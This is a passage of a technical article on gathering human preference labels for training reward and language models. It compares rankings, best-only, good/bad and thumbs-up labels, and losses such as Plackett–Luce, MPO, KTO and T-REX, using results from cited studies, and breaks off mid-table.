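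Spending more time on each label can be worthwhile. In *DxHF* (2025), 160 people judged pairs of chatbot responses, with or without an interface that breaks each response into short claims and highlights the relevant ones. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels 61.6 percent of the time without the interface and 66.3 percent with it, but using it added 18 seconds per judgement. Both rates are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so this small improvement roughly doubles the information in a label. The interface therefore yields more information per second of labelling if a judgement without it takes longer than about 18 seconds. The study used only ten pairs of responses, so the gain could differ on other material.

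### How many responses to show

The best group size depends on the type of label. Under the table's assumptions, full rankings yield 4.3 units per hour for groups of two responses, 7.7 for four, 8.6 for five and 9.5 for nine. Groups of five achieve most of this gain, and ranking nine responses takes 39 minutes of concentration. Best-only labels yield 4.3 units per hour for groups of two but 1.9 for groups of nine, so an annotator who will only pick the best response should see two at a time.

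People are not necessarily less reliable when they choose from a larger group of responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers who picked the best of four responses agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers who compared two summaries agreed about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Both rates are a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The choice of annotators made more difference, as the 2019 researchers agreed with hired labellers on only 38 percent of the sentiment tasks and 46 percent of the summaries.

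If groups are too large, annotators start to skim. They spend less time on each response as groups grow, choose responses near the top of the screen too often, and order the middle responses differently when they rank the same group again. To detect this, the interface has to shuffle the responses and record their positions and the time taken.

### Which responses to show

Groups of near-identical responses are a bad choice for labelling because they produce many ties, or rankings that change when the labelling is repeated. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" Most people could easily rank the answers "Paris", "Lyon" and "Delhi", but they would struggle to rank three correct answers that differ only in wording. Groups can also be too easy to rank. Then everyone agrees, the same model wins nearly every time, and the reward model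 soon predicts the labels and learns nothing more from them.

Active selection uses an algorithm to choose what annotators see. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, decide which groups to label when the budget does not cover all of them. Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume a reward that is linear in d known features. The algorithm gives each group i a share π(i) of the labels, choosing the shares that maximise

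log det(sum over i of π(i) × Aᵢ Aᵢᵀ)

If annotators will rank the responses, the matrix Aᵢ has one column for each pair of responses in group i, containing the difference between their features. If annotators will give each response an absolute score, each column contains one response's features. The determinant is large when the chosen groups vary in every feature, so that no weight is poorly estimated. The formula does not use the annotators' answers, so the whole plan can be made before labelling starts.

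Mukherjee and colleagues give an example of how picking groups at random can fail. If a feature occurs in only one of L groups, random selection gives that group only 1/L of the labels. With d features and n labels, the bound on the squared error is then of the order of dL/n, compared with d²/n for the optimal design. For three features and 1,000 groups, the bound for random selection is about 333 times as large. In tests on existing question-answering data, choosing labels by the optimal design also led to more correctly ordered pairs than the alternatives did.

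Other methods choose pairs while labelling is under way. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several in a simulation with 100 items and no human annotators. The best one borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. It favours pairs whose outcome is uncertain, which are those with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that the first item wins. It needed just under 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. The paper reports about 550 comparisons for the same method in another experiment, so the size of the saving is unclear. A group of five responses has only ten pairs, so there is also much less to gain there.

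In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, an algorithm selected two, and another language model judged which was better. Selecting pairs with a large predicted gap in quality worked best, both for training reward models and for training language models directly, and matched or beat other methods with as little as a sixth of the data.

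Part of the explanation may be that the two studies estimate different things. A comparison gives the most information about two particular items' scores when its outcome is uncertain. A reward model learns the weights of features that many responses share. One comparison's information about a weight is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in that feature, where p is the probability that the better response wins. If a single feature accounts for the whole gap in reward, that information is greatest at a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92 percent of the time.

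### Which label to ask for

A full ranking is the obvious choice when responses are long and annotators can tell them apart. Asking only for the best and worst responses is almost as informative, and annotators don't have to order the middle ones, which are usually the hardest. For five equally good responses, this keeps 87 percent of the full ranking's information under Plackett–Luce and 85 percent under normally distributed noise, so the share kept depends little on which end of the ranking people judge more reliably. In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022), choosing the best and worst of four short phrases took 30 to 40 seconds.

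Scoring each response separately avoids comparisons. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to rate a caption, and comparing captions was not significantly faster, partly because it involved about twice as much reading. The paper also cites an art-evaluation task where ratings took 27 seconds and comparisons took 10, so scoring may be slow when the judgement is difficult. In the budgeting experiment, people who assigned points to projects took longer than those who ranked them. They were also the worst at recalling their own vote, while those who ranked were the best.

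An annotator can also compare whole sets. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software clustered short clips of a simulated robot, and ten experts said which of two clusters was better. Given 21 minutes with each method, they produced 86.7 percent more pairwise preferences by comparing clusters than by comparing single pairs, and the error rate was 10.8 percent rather than 12.8 percent. But the experts found the interface more demanding, and the improvement in the trained robots was not statistically significant. The extra preferences also overlap, since one judgement produces several of them. In simulations with an equal number of preferences, comparing automatically chosen clusters gave worse results than comparing single pairs.

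One way to detect a bad choice of label is to have the same judge label the same group again. Devine had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, shuffling the responses each time. Only 8.4 percent of top responses held first place in all five rankings, and 20.2 percent of bottom responses held last place. Agreement across five rankings is a strict test, since a judge with a 61 percent chance of putting the same response first each time would do so all five times in only 8.4 percent of groups. GPT-4 ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so the changes came largely from the order of the responses. Shuffling the responses and averaging several rankings reduces this effect.

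Last place was more stable, which supports asking for the worst response, at least with this judge. The two lowest-ranked models had almost the same average score, while the top model had a clear lead, so one consistently poor model does not explain this stability.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68.0 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent if they had first called it "much better" and 58.6 percent if they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance, though it is in the expected direction. Overall, participants agreed with their own earlier choices no more often than different people agreed with each other in the summary study, so some disagreement between annotators probably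 arises because each annotator is inconsistent.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses annotators' response times to measure how strong their preferences are, because asking them for strength takes extra effort. It assumes that people decide faster when one option is clearly better. The method ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster ones. On artificial data, it matched a Bradley–Terry model using 61 to 83 percent of the comparisons. The response times were simulated, and real ones also depend on text length.

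### Whether one ordering fits the judge

A ranking requires a judge to put responses in a single order, while separate comparisons can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Most models of preference treat cycles as noise around one true order, but the usual kind of noise follows a recognisable pattern. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates.

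Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven language models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items on four tasks: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. A single ordering with noise could not explain violations as large as those they found, even with the wording and the order of presentation held fixed. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, a model chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to hit the old woman rather than the athlete.

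Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several internally consistent orderings and uses one for each answer. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models often predicted new answers better than a single Bradley–Terry model. The evidence against a single ordering is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. For the model Gemma 4 31B, fitting the mixture gave only one ordering on three of the four tasks, although the test had rejected a single ordering on those tasks too. Another model needed nearly five orderings for city populations, where there is one correct order and no clash of values. Fitting the mixture to human answers to the moral dilemmas also gave two or three orderings, but these answers came from many people, who may disagree with one another.

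A ranking can't contain a cycle, so rankings look consistent even when the judge's preferences are cyclic. Collecting all the pairs separately for a small sample of groups would reveal this inconsistency. Repeated rankings of one group could also reveal it, if two quite different orders kept recurring.

### How many annotators

A second label on one group takes as much work as a first label on another, because the second annotator has to read everything again. The usual choice is one label per group. OpenAI researchers working on summaries usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021), giving each comparison to one random worker also required the least labelling effort to find the better of two models.

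Three labels provide more information when they are spread over three pairs than when they are all on one. If every pair has a correct answer and labellers make independent mistakes, two labellers who agree 73 percent of the time are each right 84 percent of the time, and a majority of three is right 93 percent of the time. Three labels on one pair then provide 0.71 bits of information about which responses are better, while one label on each of three pairs provides 1.09 bits in total.

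Ranking each group several times can still help to decide which groups to keep. Devine used Kendall's W to measure how well the five GPT-4 rankings of each group agreed, and trained models on the most consistent groups. In five of six languages, the model trained on the most consistent half did at least as well as the one trained on all the groups. For both models, the best and worst responses were taken from all five rankings, so the experiment does not show whether five rankings of one group are better than single rankings of five groups. With human labels, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that filtering generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than others, but better than nothing.

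If each group of responses has only one label, it is impossible to tell whether annotators disagree because of carelessness or taste. Having several people label a small share of the groups, and having the same person label some groups twice, separates the two causes. If people agree with themselves much more than with each other, they have different preferences, and a single reward model will average over those preferences.

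### Whether to allow ties

A tie option spares annotators arbitrary choices and makes the recorded preferences more reliable, because annotators are most likely to change their minds about close pairs. But it also gives them an easy way to avoid difficult decisions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could answer "about the same", and did so in 148 of 821 judgements (18 percent).

When an interface doesn't offer ties, annotators record them as weak preferences. A large share of comparisons that reverse on a retest, or that depend on which response came first, is a sign of this. Signs that an interface makes ties too convenient can include a few annotators with very high tie rates, or ties on pairs that other people find easy.

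A scale with "slightly better", "much better" and a tie in the middle lets whoever trains the model decide later which answers to use. The memory study used only the clear preferences for its reward model because the slight ones were less consistent, which left just 291 of the 821 judgements. The summary researchers found that even low-confidence labels improved their reward model, so it seems better to collect the slight preferences and test whether they help before discarding them.

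## Training on groups without a ranking

The most direct way to use an unlabelled group of responses is supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce the text it trains on. This needs no preferences, whereas a preference likelihood gives no training signal without them. Whether fine-tuning teaches the model anything depends on where the responses came from.

### Imitating an unlabelled group

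Suppose the model wrote the responses itself, and let π(y|x) be the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Over the model's own samples, the average gradient of the log-probability is

E[∇ log π(y|x)] = Σ π(y|x) × ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x)

Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

The sums cover every possible response, and the last step holds because probabilities add up to 1. Training a model to imitate its own unlabelled responses therefore doesn't change it on average.

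For example, suppose the model gives only the five egg responses, A half the time and each of the others an eighth of the time. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each response. Imitating A raises A's score by an amount proportional to 0.5, and imitating any other response lowers A's score by the same amount. Each happens half the time, so the two effects cancel. A common response is imitated more often than a rare one, but each imitation changes the scores less.

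Real training sets are finite, so training still changes the model, but the changes depend on which responses happened to be sampled rather than on which are good. Larger samples make these changes smaller. If the process is repeated many times with small samples, the random changes accumulate, and a response that disappears by chance will seldom come back.

The result changes if the responses come from another source, which gives response y with probability q(y|x). The average push on each response's score is then q − π, where π is the model's own probability of giving that response. If an expert gives A 80 percent of the time and the model gives it 50 percent, A's score gets a push of 0.3, and training continues until the model's probabilities match the expert's. Nobody has labelled these responses either, but someone chose the expert for being better than the model. The model also copies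 the expert's faults, so D becomes more likely if the expert gives it more often than the model does.

A better source can be the same model with more information. In *GATES* (2026), a model answers questions with access to a relevant document and is then trained to produce the same reasoning without the document. The method keeps only reasoning that passes a test of consensus among several attempts. Imitating a better source can still lower accuracy. When the model was trained on the final answers alone, its accuracy without the document fell to between 10 and 12 percent.

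Changing the sampling settings also creates a different source of responses. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained each model on its own solutions without checking whether any were correct. The largest improvement was in a model with 30 billion parameters, which went from solving 42.4 percent of test problems at the first attempt to solving 55.3 percent.

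This is consistent with the zero-gradient result because the solutions did not come from the model's ordinary distribution. Zhang and colleagues changed the sampling temperature and cut off unlikely tokens. They explain that the cutoff removes errors at places in a program where only one token is right, but leaves real alternatives where several approaches are possible. Adjusting only the temperature of the original model got it no higher than 43.5 percent. The method teaches the model to write with fewer slips, but it can't teach it which of two well-formed answers people prefer, because the training includes no information about that preference.

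### Labels that a model makes for itself

A filter splits an unlabelled group into good and bad responses. If the model imitates only its own responses that pass the filter, the average gradient is ∇ log P(G), where G is the set of responses that pass and P(G) is the probability that the model produces one. Training therefore makes the model more likely to produce responses that pass, and the quality of the result depends on the filter.

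In *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee, 2026), a model filters its own training data. The model writes several candidate solutions to each question, judges each one repeatedly in several stages, and trains on those it accepts. This improved first-attempt accuracy on new questions in maths, science and code.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026) gets its labels from a vote. The model answers a question many times, and if enough of the answers agree, the majority answer becomes a provisional solution. The model then uses this solution to correct its attempts that reached a different answer. On five sets of competition maths problems, this method improved two versions of the model Qwen3 by 8.5 and 10.7 percent on average. The method also did slightly better than a similar one that had access to the true answers.

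Voting works only if answers can match exactly and correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. Maths problems often meet both conditions. But five differently worded pieces of advice about eggs have no majority, and a popular misconception would win the vote. Zhang and colleagues note that extended training on rewards based on majority votes has led to collapse, and *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes purely self-made signals as unstable and prone to drift. Its remedy is to add one answer from a stronger model to each group as a known good example.

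### Ranked and unranked demonstrations in robot learning

Earlier work in robot learning tested what a ranking adds. A demonstration is a recording of someone performing a task, such as playing a video game, and corresponds to a response in a group. Some methods copy the demonstrator's actions. Others use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximise it.

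Unranked demonstrations are compatible with too many reward functions. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any set of demonstrations optimal. A single pair with a known winner rules out this reward.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives an example with three actions, each leading to a different state. An expert always takes the first action. A reward of 1 for the first state and 0 for the other two explains this behavior perfectly, although one of those two states may be far worse than the other. If the first action later stops working, a policy that relies on this reward has no basis for choosing between the remaining two. Similarly, a label that marks only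 the best of three responses doesn't show which of the other two is better.

To measure the ambiguity, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let Φ(π) be the average totals of these features that a policy π collects, and let w be the unknown weights. If policy π1 is at least as good as π2, then

w · (Φ(π1) − Φ(π2)) ≥ 0

Each such comparison restricts the weights to one side of a plane, and the reward ambiguity is the volume of weights that satisfies all the comparisons. Brown and colleagues prove that a total ranking of the policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing which policy is optimal. A total ranking includes every comparison between the best policy and the others, and the additional comparisons among the rest cannot enlarge the volume. The proposition does not show how much the volume shrinks, and it assumes that the ranking contains no errors.

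They also estimate that each randomly chosen comparison halves the ambiguity, so seven would remove 99 percent of it. This is too optimistic for comparisons from the same ranking. A ranking of five implies ten comparisons, which would leave about a thousandth of the possible rewards if each one halved them. But the ranking has only 120 possible outcomes, so on average it leaves at least 1/120 of the possible rewards.

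### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced for ranked demonstrations, trains a neural network to give a reward to each state, such as a moment in a game. It adds up these rewards over a demonstration and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of totals. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so T-REX mostly trains on short clips, each of which gets the rank of the demonstration it came from. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to maximise the learned reward.

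Given twelve mediocre demonstrations of each of eight Atari games, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout, it scored 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero, it scored 0, compared with 13,235. Two methods that imitate unranked demonstrations did worse than T-REX in seven of the eight games. These results favour rankings, but T-REX was also designed to surpass its demonstrations, while the other two methods were designed to reproduce them.

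T-REX could learn from imperfect rankings. In a simulated robot task, it tolerated errors in up to about 15 percent of pairs. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare videos of the games. The majority judgements were right for 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

A ranking can also come from an assumption instead of a judge. D-REX, the method of Brown, Goo and Niekum, starts from unranked demonstrations and trains a policy to copy them. It then makes this policy take random actions more and more often and ranks the resulting behaviour, with the least random highest. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. The final policy beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The gain depends on the assumption that added randomness makes behaviour worse. The researchers checked this in their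 tasks and found that, on average, it was nearly always true.

### The grid-world comparison

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) compared ranked and unranked demonstrations on 100 grid worlds. In each one, an agent moved around a six-by-six grid whose squares had four kinds of feature, and the reward depended on these features. The suboptimal demonstrations were random walks, ranked by the true reward. The numbers below are policy losses, or how much less reward the learned policy earns than the best possible one.

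| Demonstrations | Learning method | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal, unranked | Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Suboptimal, ranked | Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Optimal, unranked | Bayesian IRL | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

With 30 random walks as suboptimal demonstrations, the loss was about 500 times as large without the ranking as with it. Collecting more unranked random walks hardly reduced the loss. Thirty unranked demonstrations of optimal behaviour worked as well as 30 ranked random walks, so a ranking can be unnecessary when the demonstrations are good enough.

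The researchers also tried splitting 20 suboptimal demonstrations into good and bad. Marking the best one good and the worst one bad gave a loss of 1.120. The loss was 0.843 with two of each, 1.124 with five of each, and 2.111 with ten of each. A ranking of the same 20 demonstrations gave a loss of 0.006.

The learning method changed along with the labels, so these differences do not measure the value of an ordering alone. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) assumes that a demonstrator nearly always picks the best action. In this experiment, the assumed probability of an action was proportional to exp(50 × Q), where Q is the total reward from taking the action and then acting optimally. An action whose Q is 0.1 lower is then about 150 times less likely. Bayesian REX makes no assumption about the demonstrator's skill and uses only the Bradley–Terry model of which demonstration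 is better.

A random walk does not depend on the reward, so without a ranking it contains no information about the reward. Bayesian IRL assumes every step is deliberate, so its estimates are confident even when the walks are random. This false assumption may account for much of the loss of 3.158. A learner that modelled the walks as random would ignore them and might have done better. The same problem probably explains why splitting all 20 walks in half did worst, since that marked mediocre walks as good. A cleaner comparison would have given Bayesian REX the pairs implied by each good/bad split.

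Bayesian REX also shows a limit of rankings. After learning from twelve ranked demonstrations of Breakout, it predicted a higher return for a policy that never released the ball than for four policies that played the game. No demonstration had shown this behaviour. When Brown and colleagues added it to the ranking as the worst example, along with one new best example, the predicted return for the policy that never released the ball fell from 41.2 to −5.0. The original twelve demonstrations were already fully ranked, so ordering them in more detail could not have achieved this.

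### Best-only labels

For language models, partly labelled groups can use the same model of choice as full rankings, so the learning method need not change so drastically. A best-only label on A uses the first step of the Plackett–Luce model. The training loss is

loss = −log [exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + … + exp(r(E)))]

This is the usual softmax loss for choosing one item out of several. When training a reward model, r is the score that model gives a response, and when training the language model directly, r is the implicit reward, as in DPO. If all five responses in a group start with equal rewards, the loss is initially log 5, or about 1.61.

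Splitting the label into four comparisons that A wins is also valid, but it weights the losing responses differently. Suppose B has a reward of 1 and the other four responses have 0. The softmax loss pushes B's reward down 2.7 times as hard as C's, while the four separate comparisons push it down only 1.5 times as hard. The softmax loss therefore concentrates more on the response most likely to be chosen instead of A. Neither method distinguishes a mediocre response from a terrible one, except through what the model has learned from other groups.

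### Good/bad splits

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, extend this loss to a set of good responses. Their method, MPO, adds up the good responses in the numerator:

loss = −log [sum of exp(r) over the good responses / sum of exp(r) over all responses]

Here r is again the implicit reward. The loss becomes the best-only loss if only one response in the group is good, and the DPO loss if the group consists of one good and one bad response.

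Suppose that A and B are good and C, D and E are bad. Before training, all the implicit rewards are 0, the fraction is 2/5, and the loss is 0.92. If training brings the rewards to the familiar 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the loss becomes

−log [(7.389 + 2.718) / 11.610] = −log 0.87 = 0.14

If A and B swap rewards, the numerator becomes 2.718 + 7.389 and the loss stays at 0.14. The loss also stays the same if C, D and E swap rewards among themselves. By contrast, the Plackett–Luce loss for the full ranking A, B, C, D, E would rise from 1.61 to 2.36 if A and B swapped. MPO therefore uses no order within either set, as it should when the responses in each set are unranked.

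The fraction of 0.87 is the probability that a single choice from the group would be A or B. The probability that a judge would mark exactly A and B as good is lower, at 0.60 for these rewards. As a result, the MPO loss can be low even when only one of the good responses has a high reward. If A has a reward of 5, B has −5 and the three bad responses have 0, the loss is 0.02, even though B is below every bad response. Using the exact likelihood of the split would give a loss of 6.1.

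MPO can also widen the gap between responses that have the same label. It pushes each good response in proportion to its current exp(r), so if A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, it pushes A 2.7 times as strongly as B. Someone who wants a model to keep producing several kinds of good answer should check that it does not end up producing only one.

Noisy labels make this worse. In the earlier example of three responses with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, judges who mark two as good include C, the worst response, about 30 percent of the time. With unlimited labels, MPO still pushes C's reward down without limit, because whenever C is in the good set, A or B is there too and can satisfy the loss. Like rank-breaking, MPO also puts A above B by 1.52 instead of 1. The mistake about C may do little harm if the only goal is to produce the best response, but MPO is a poor way to fit a reward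 model that must measure how bad responses are.

#### MPO in experiments

Gupta and colleagues trained two small models on responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with several scored responses each. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares their answers with a reference system's. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

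| Method | Information used | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| MPO, one response against the rest | Best-only label | 15.2 | 17.3 |
| MPO | Good/bad split | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Weighted MPO | Scores | 20.3 | 20.1 |

The split did better than one pair by 1.8 and 1.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the difference was 0.5 points for Mistral and almost zero for Llama. Since MPO learned from more responses per prompt than DPO, the gain could come from the extra responses, the different loss or both.

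In another experiment, each model wrote five new responses to every prompt. A reward model scored them, and MPO used the top two as good and the bottom two as bad. Llama reached a win rate of 49.0 percent with MPO, compared with 40.3 percent with DPO. However, Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO result from an earlier paper instead of repeating the training, so the two results may come from different responses or reward models.

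The paper's own comparisons of training time and data are more informative. Each MPO step takes longer than a DPO step because it processes more responses, but MPO was ahead of DPO whenever both had trained for the same time. It also did better with a quarter of the training data than DPO did with half. The win rate rose steadily as the number of responses per prompt increased from two to eight.

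The weighted version had the best results in the table, but it does not learn from unranked groups. It marks responses with above-average scores as good and adds α × |score − average| to each response's implicit reward, where α is a constant. If the egg responses have scores of 9, 8, 5, 3 and 0, the average is 5, so it adds 4α for A and 3α for B, and swapping their implicit rewards now changes the loss. Any study that reports weighted MPO as a method for good/bad splits therefore gives it more information than the split contains.

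### Responses marked one at a time

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response needs no group at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a loss for such labels based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the loss in this form:

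value of a good response = λD × σ(β(r − z))

value of a bad response = λU × σ(β(z − r))

loss = λ − value

In these formulas, r is the log-ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, without the factor β. λD weights good responses and λU weights bad ones, and λ is whichever of the two applies. The reference point z is the average log-ratio of responses that the trained model would write to the prompt.

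Suppose that both weights are 1 and β is 0.1, and that training has made A twice as likely as before, so r is 0.69. If z is 0, A's value is 0.517, slightly above the 0.5 it had at the start. If the model has drifted and z is 2, A's value is 0.467. To have a value above 0.5, a good response must therefore gain more probability than the model's typical response. The reference point z replaces the rejected response in DPO.

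For each of the three kinds of label, the next table gives the loss's push on the implicit reward of each of the five egg responses at the start of training. For KTO, z is held fixed.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-only, A best | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| MPO, A and B good | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| KTO, A and B good | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

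The pushes in the first two rows add up to zero because those losses depend only on differences within the group. KTO's pushes need not cancel. If a labeller gives all five responses a thumbs-up, the MPO loss is zero, but KTO still pushes all five up. KTO can therefore use the labeller's judgement that one prompt got good responses and another got bad ones, which rankings within a group don't record.

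KTO also differs from DPO in how it handles surprising labels. Its push is strongest when a response is near the reference point and fades when the response is far above or below it. If a labeller approves of a response with an implicit reward 4 below the reference point, the push is only 0.018. When the implicit rewards put a pair in the wrong order by the same amount, DPO's push is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. KTO is thus less sensitive to labelling mistakes, but it may also fail to learn from correct labels that strongly contradict the model.

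Ethayarajh and colleagues split DPO pairs into separate good and bad examples, discarding the record of which responses had been paired. KTO still matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90 percent fewer good examples. Even a simple baseline that gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1 did as well as DPO in all but the largest model.

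KTO did worse than DPO in other results. In the MPO experiments where models wrote their own responses, KTO scored 24.5 percent against 26.8 for DPO with Mistral, and 33.1 against 40.3 with Llama. The win rates for both methods come from the same earlier paper. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that whether their loss is the best choice depends on the setting. KTO changes the loss as well as the label, so neither set of results shows how much information the pairing itself contains.

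KTO is most useful where single judgements are much easier to collect than comparisons. If someone has already compared the responses in a group, converting the result into separate good and bad examples discards information without saving any labelling work.

### Copied answers and other implicit feedback

Users also signal their preferences unintentionally, for instance when they copy or share an answer. These signals take almost no effort to collect, but most of them are positive. A user who does not copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have found what they needed just by reading it.

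Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

copied = liked × active

Both variables are 0 or 1, and "active" means that this user would copy a good answer in this situation. Both are 1 when the user copies an answer. If the user doesn't copy it, they may have liked it but had no reason to copy it, or they may have disliked it, whether or not they would have copied a better one.

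Users may like an answer without copying it, and how often this happens depends on the situation. Suppose that users like 60 of every 100 answers and copy only answers they like. For factual questions, where they copy 90 percent of the answers they like, they copy 54 and like 6 of the remaining 46, or 13 percent. In casual conversation, where they copy only 5 percent of the answers they like, they copy 3 and like 57 of the remaining 97, or 59 percent. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as bad would learn to prefer factual answers to conversation, although users like both equally often.

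ImplicitRM, a method from Wang and colleagues, estimates the chance that the user liked each answer and the chance that the user was active. From these it calculates how likely an uncopied answer is to be good. If the result is 59 percent, the answer counts as 59 percent of a good example and 41 percent of a bad one. The method re-estimates the chances and relabels the answers during training, so that better estimates lead to better labels.

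In tests on three public datasets, the simplest approach, treating every uncopied answer as bad, explained 12, 15 and 55 percent of the variation in the true labels, while ImplicitRM explained 31, 52 and 79 percent. The best existing methods reached 28, 48 and 75 percent, though several others did worse than the simplest approach on at least one dataset. The choice of method mattered most when few users copied the answers they liked. On one dataset, ImplicitRM led the simplest approach by about 65 percentage points when 10 percent of users copied the answers they liked, and by about 10 points when 90 percent did.

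The copies in these tests were simulated from explicit ratings, so it is unclear how well the method would work on real user logs. Copying data alone also cannot determine both how often users like an answer and how often they copy the answers they like. If users copy 18 percent of a certain kind of answer, they might like 60 percent and copy 30 percent of those, or like 30 percent and copy 60 percent of those. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates of these probabilities are correct. A small set of explicit ratings from the same users would help check these estimates.

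When an interface shows several answers at once, copying one of them can serve as a best-only label for the softmax loss, but only if the user considered every answer. If the answers are A to E, a user who reads from the top and copies B because it is good enough gives no evidence against C, D or E. Training on that copy as a best-only label would teach the reward model to prefer whatever the interface shows first.

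## Training on full and top-k rankings

Several losses can train a model on a full ranking, and they do not all correct the same mistakes. Suppose a judge has ranked four of the egg responses A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and the model in training currently gives them implicit rewards of 2, 0, 1 and −1. The model agrees with the judge except that it ranks C above B.

The table shows how strongly each loss raises or lowers the four implicit rewards. Each row is scaled so that the increases add up to 100, because the overall size of a loss matters little when the learning rate can compensate for it.

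| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst only | +100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| All pairs | +33 | +67 | −67 | −33 |
| Plackett–Luce | +35 | +65 | −76 | −24 |
| LiPO-λ (weighted pairs) | +86 | +14 | −68 | −32 |
| Permutative Preference Alignment (smoothed ranking score) | +69 | +31 | −86 | −14 |
| Mallows-RMJ (order only) | +80 | +20 | −73 | −27 |
| f-RPO, total variation (winners against losers) | +46 | +54 | −19 | −109 |
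| f-RPO, reverse KL (winners against losers) | +21 | +79 | −68 | −201 |

Training on only the best and worst responses does not correct the mistake. LiPO-λ, Permutative Preference Alignment and Mallows-RMJ give more weight to the top of the ranking, so they mainly raise A, which is already first. The other losses raise B the most.

### Pairs from a ranking

The method that takes the least compute keeps only the best and worst responses and applies the DPO loss to that pair. Here the gap between A and D is already 3, so the loss is only 0.05 and training changes the model very little.

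Choosing the pair by its position in the ranking also distorts the learned rewards. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and judges rank them according to the Plackett–Luce model. With unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the best-against-worst pairs puts the first response 1.81 above the second and the second 1.19 above the third, when both gaps should be 1. Judges often swap two neighbouring responses, but they seldom rank the worse of the two first and the better one last, so the selected pairs contain too few reversals. The learned rewards still put the responses in the right order, but in DPO the exaggerated gaps act like a smaller β and let the trained model drift further from the reference model.

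Rank-breaking uses all the pairs:

loss = average of −log σ(r(i) − r(j)) over all pairs where i ranks above j

| Pair | Reward gap | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
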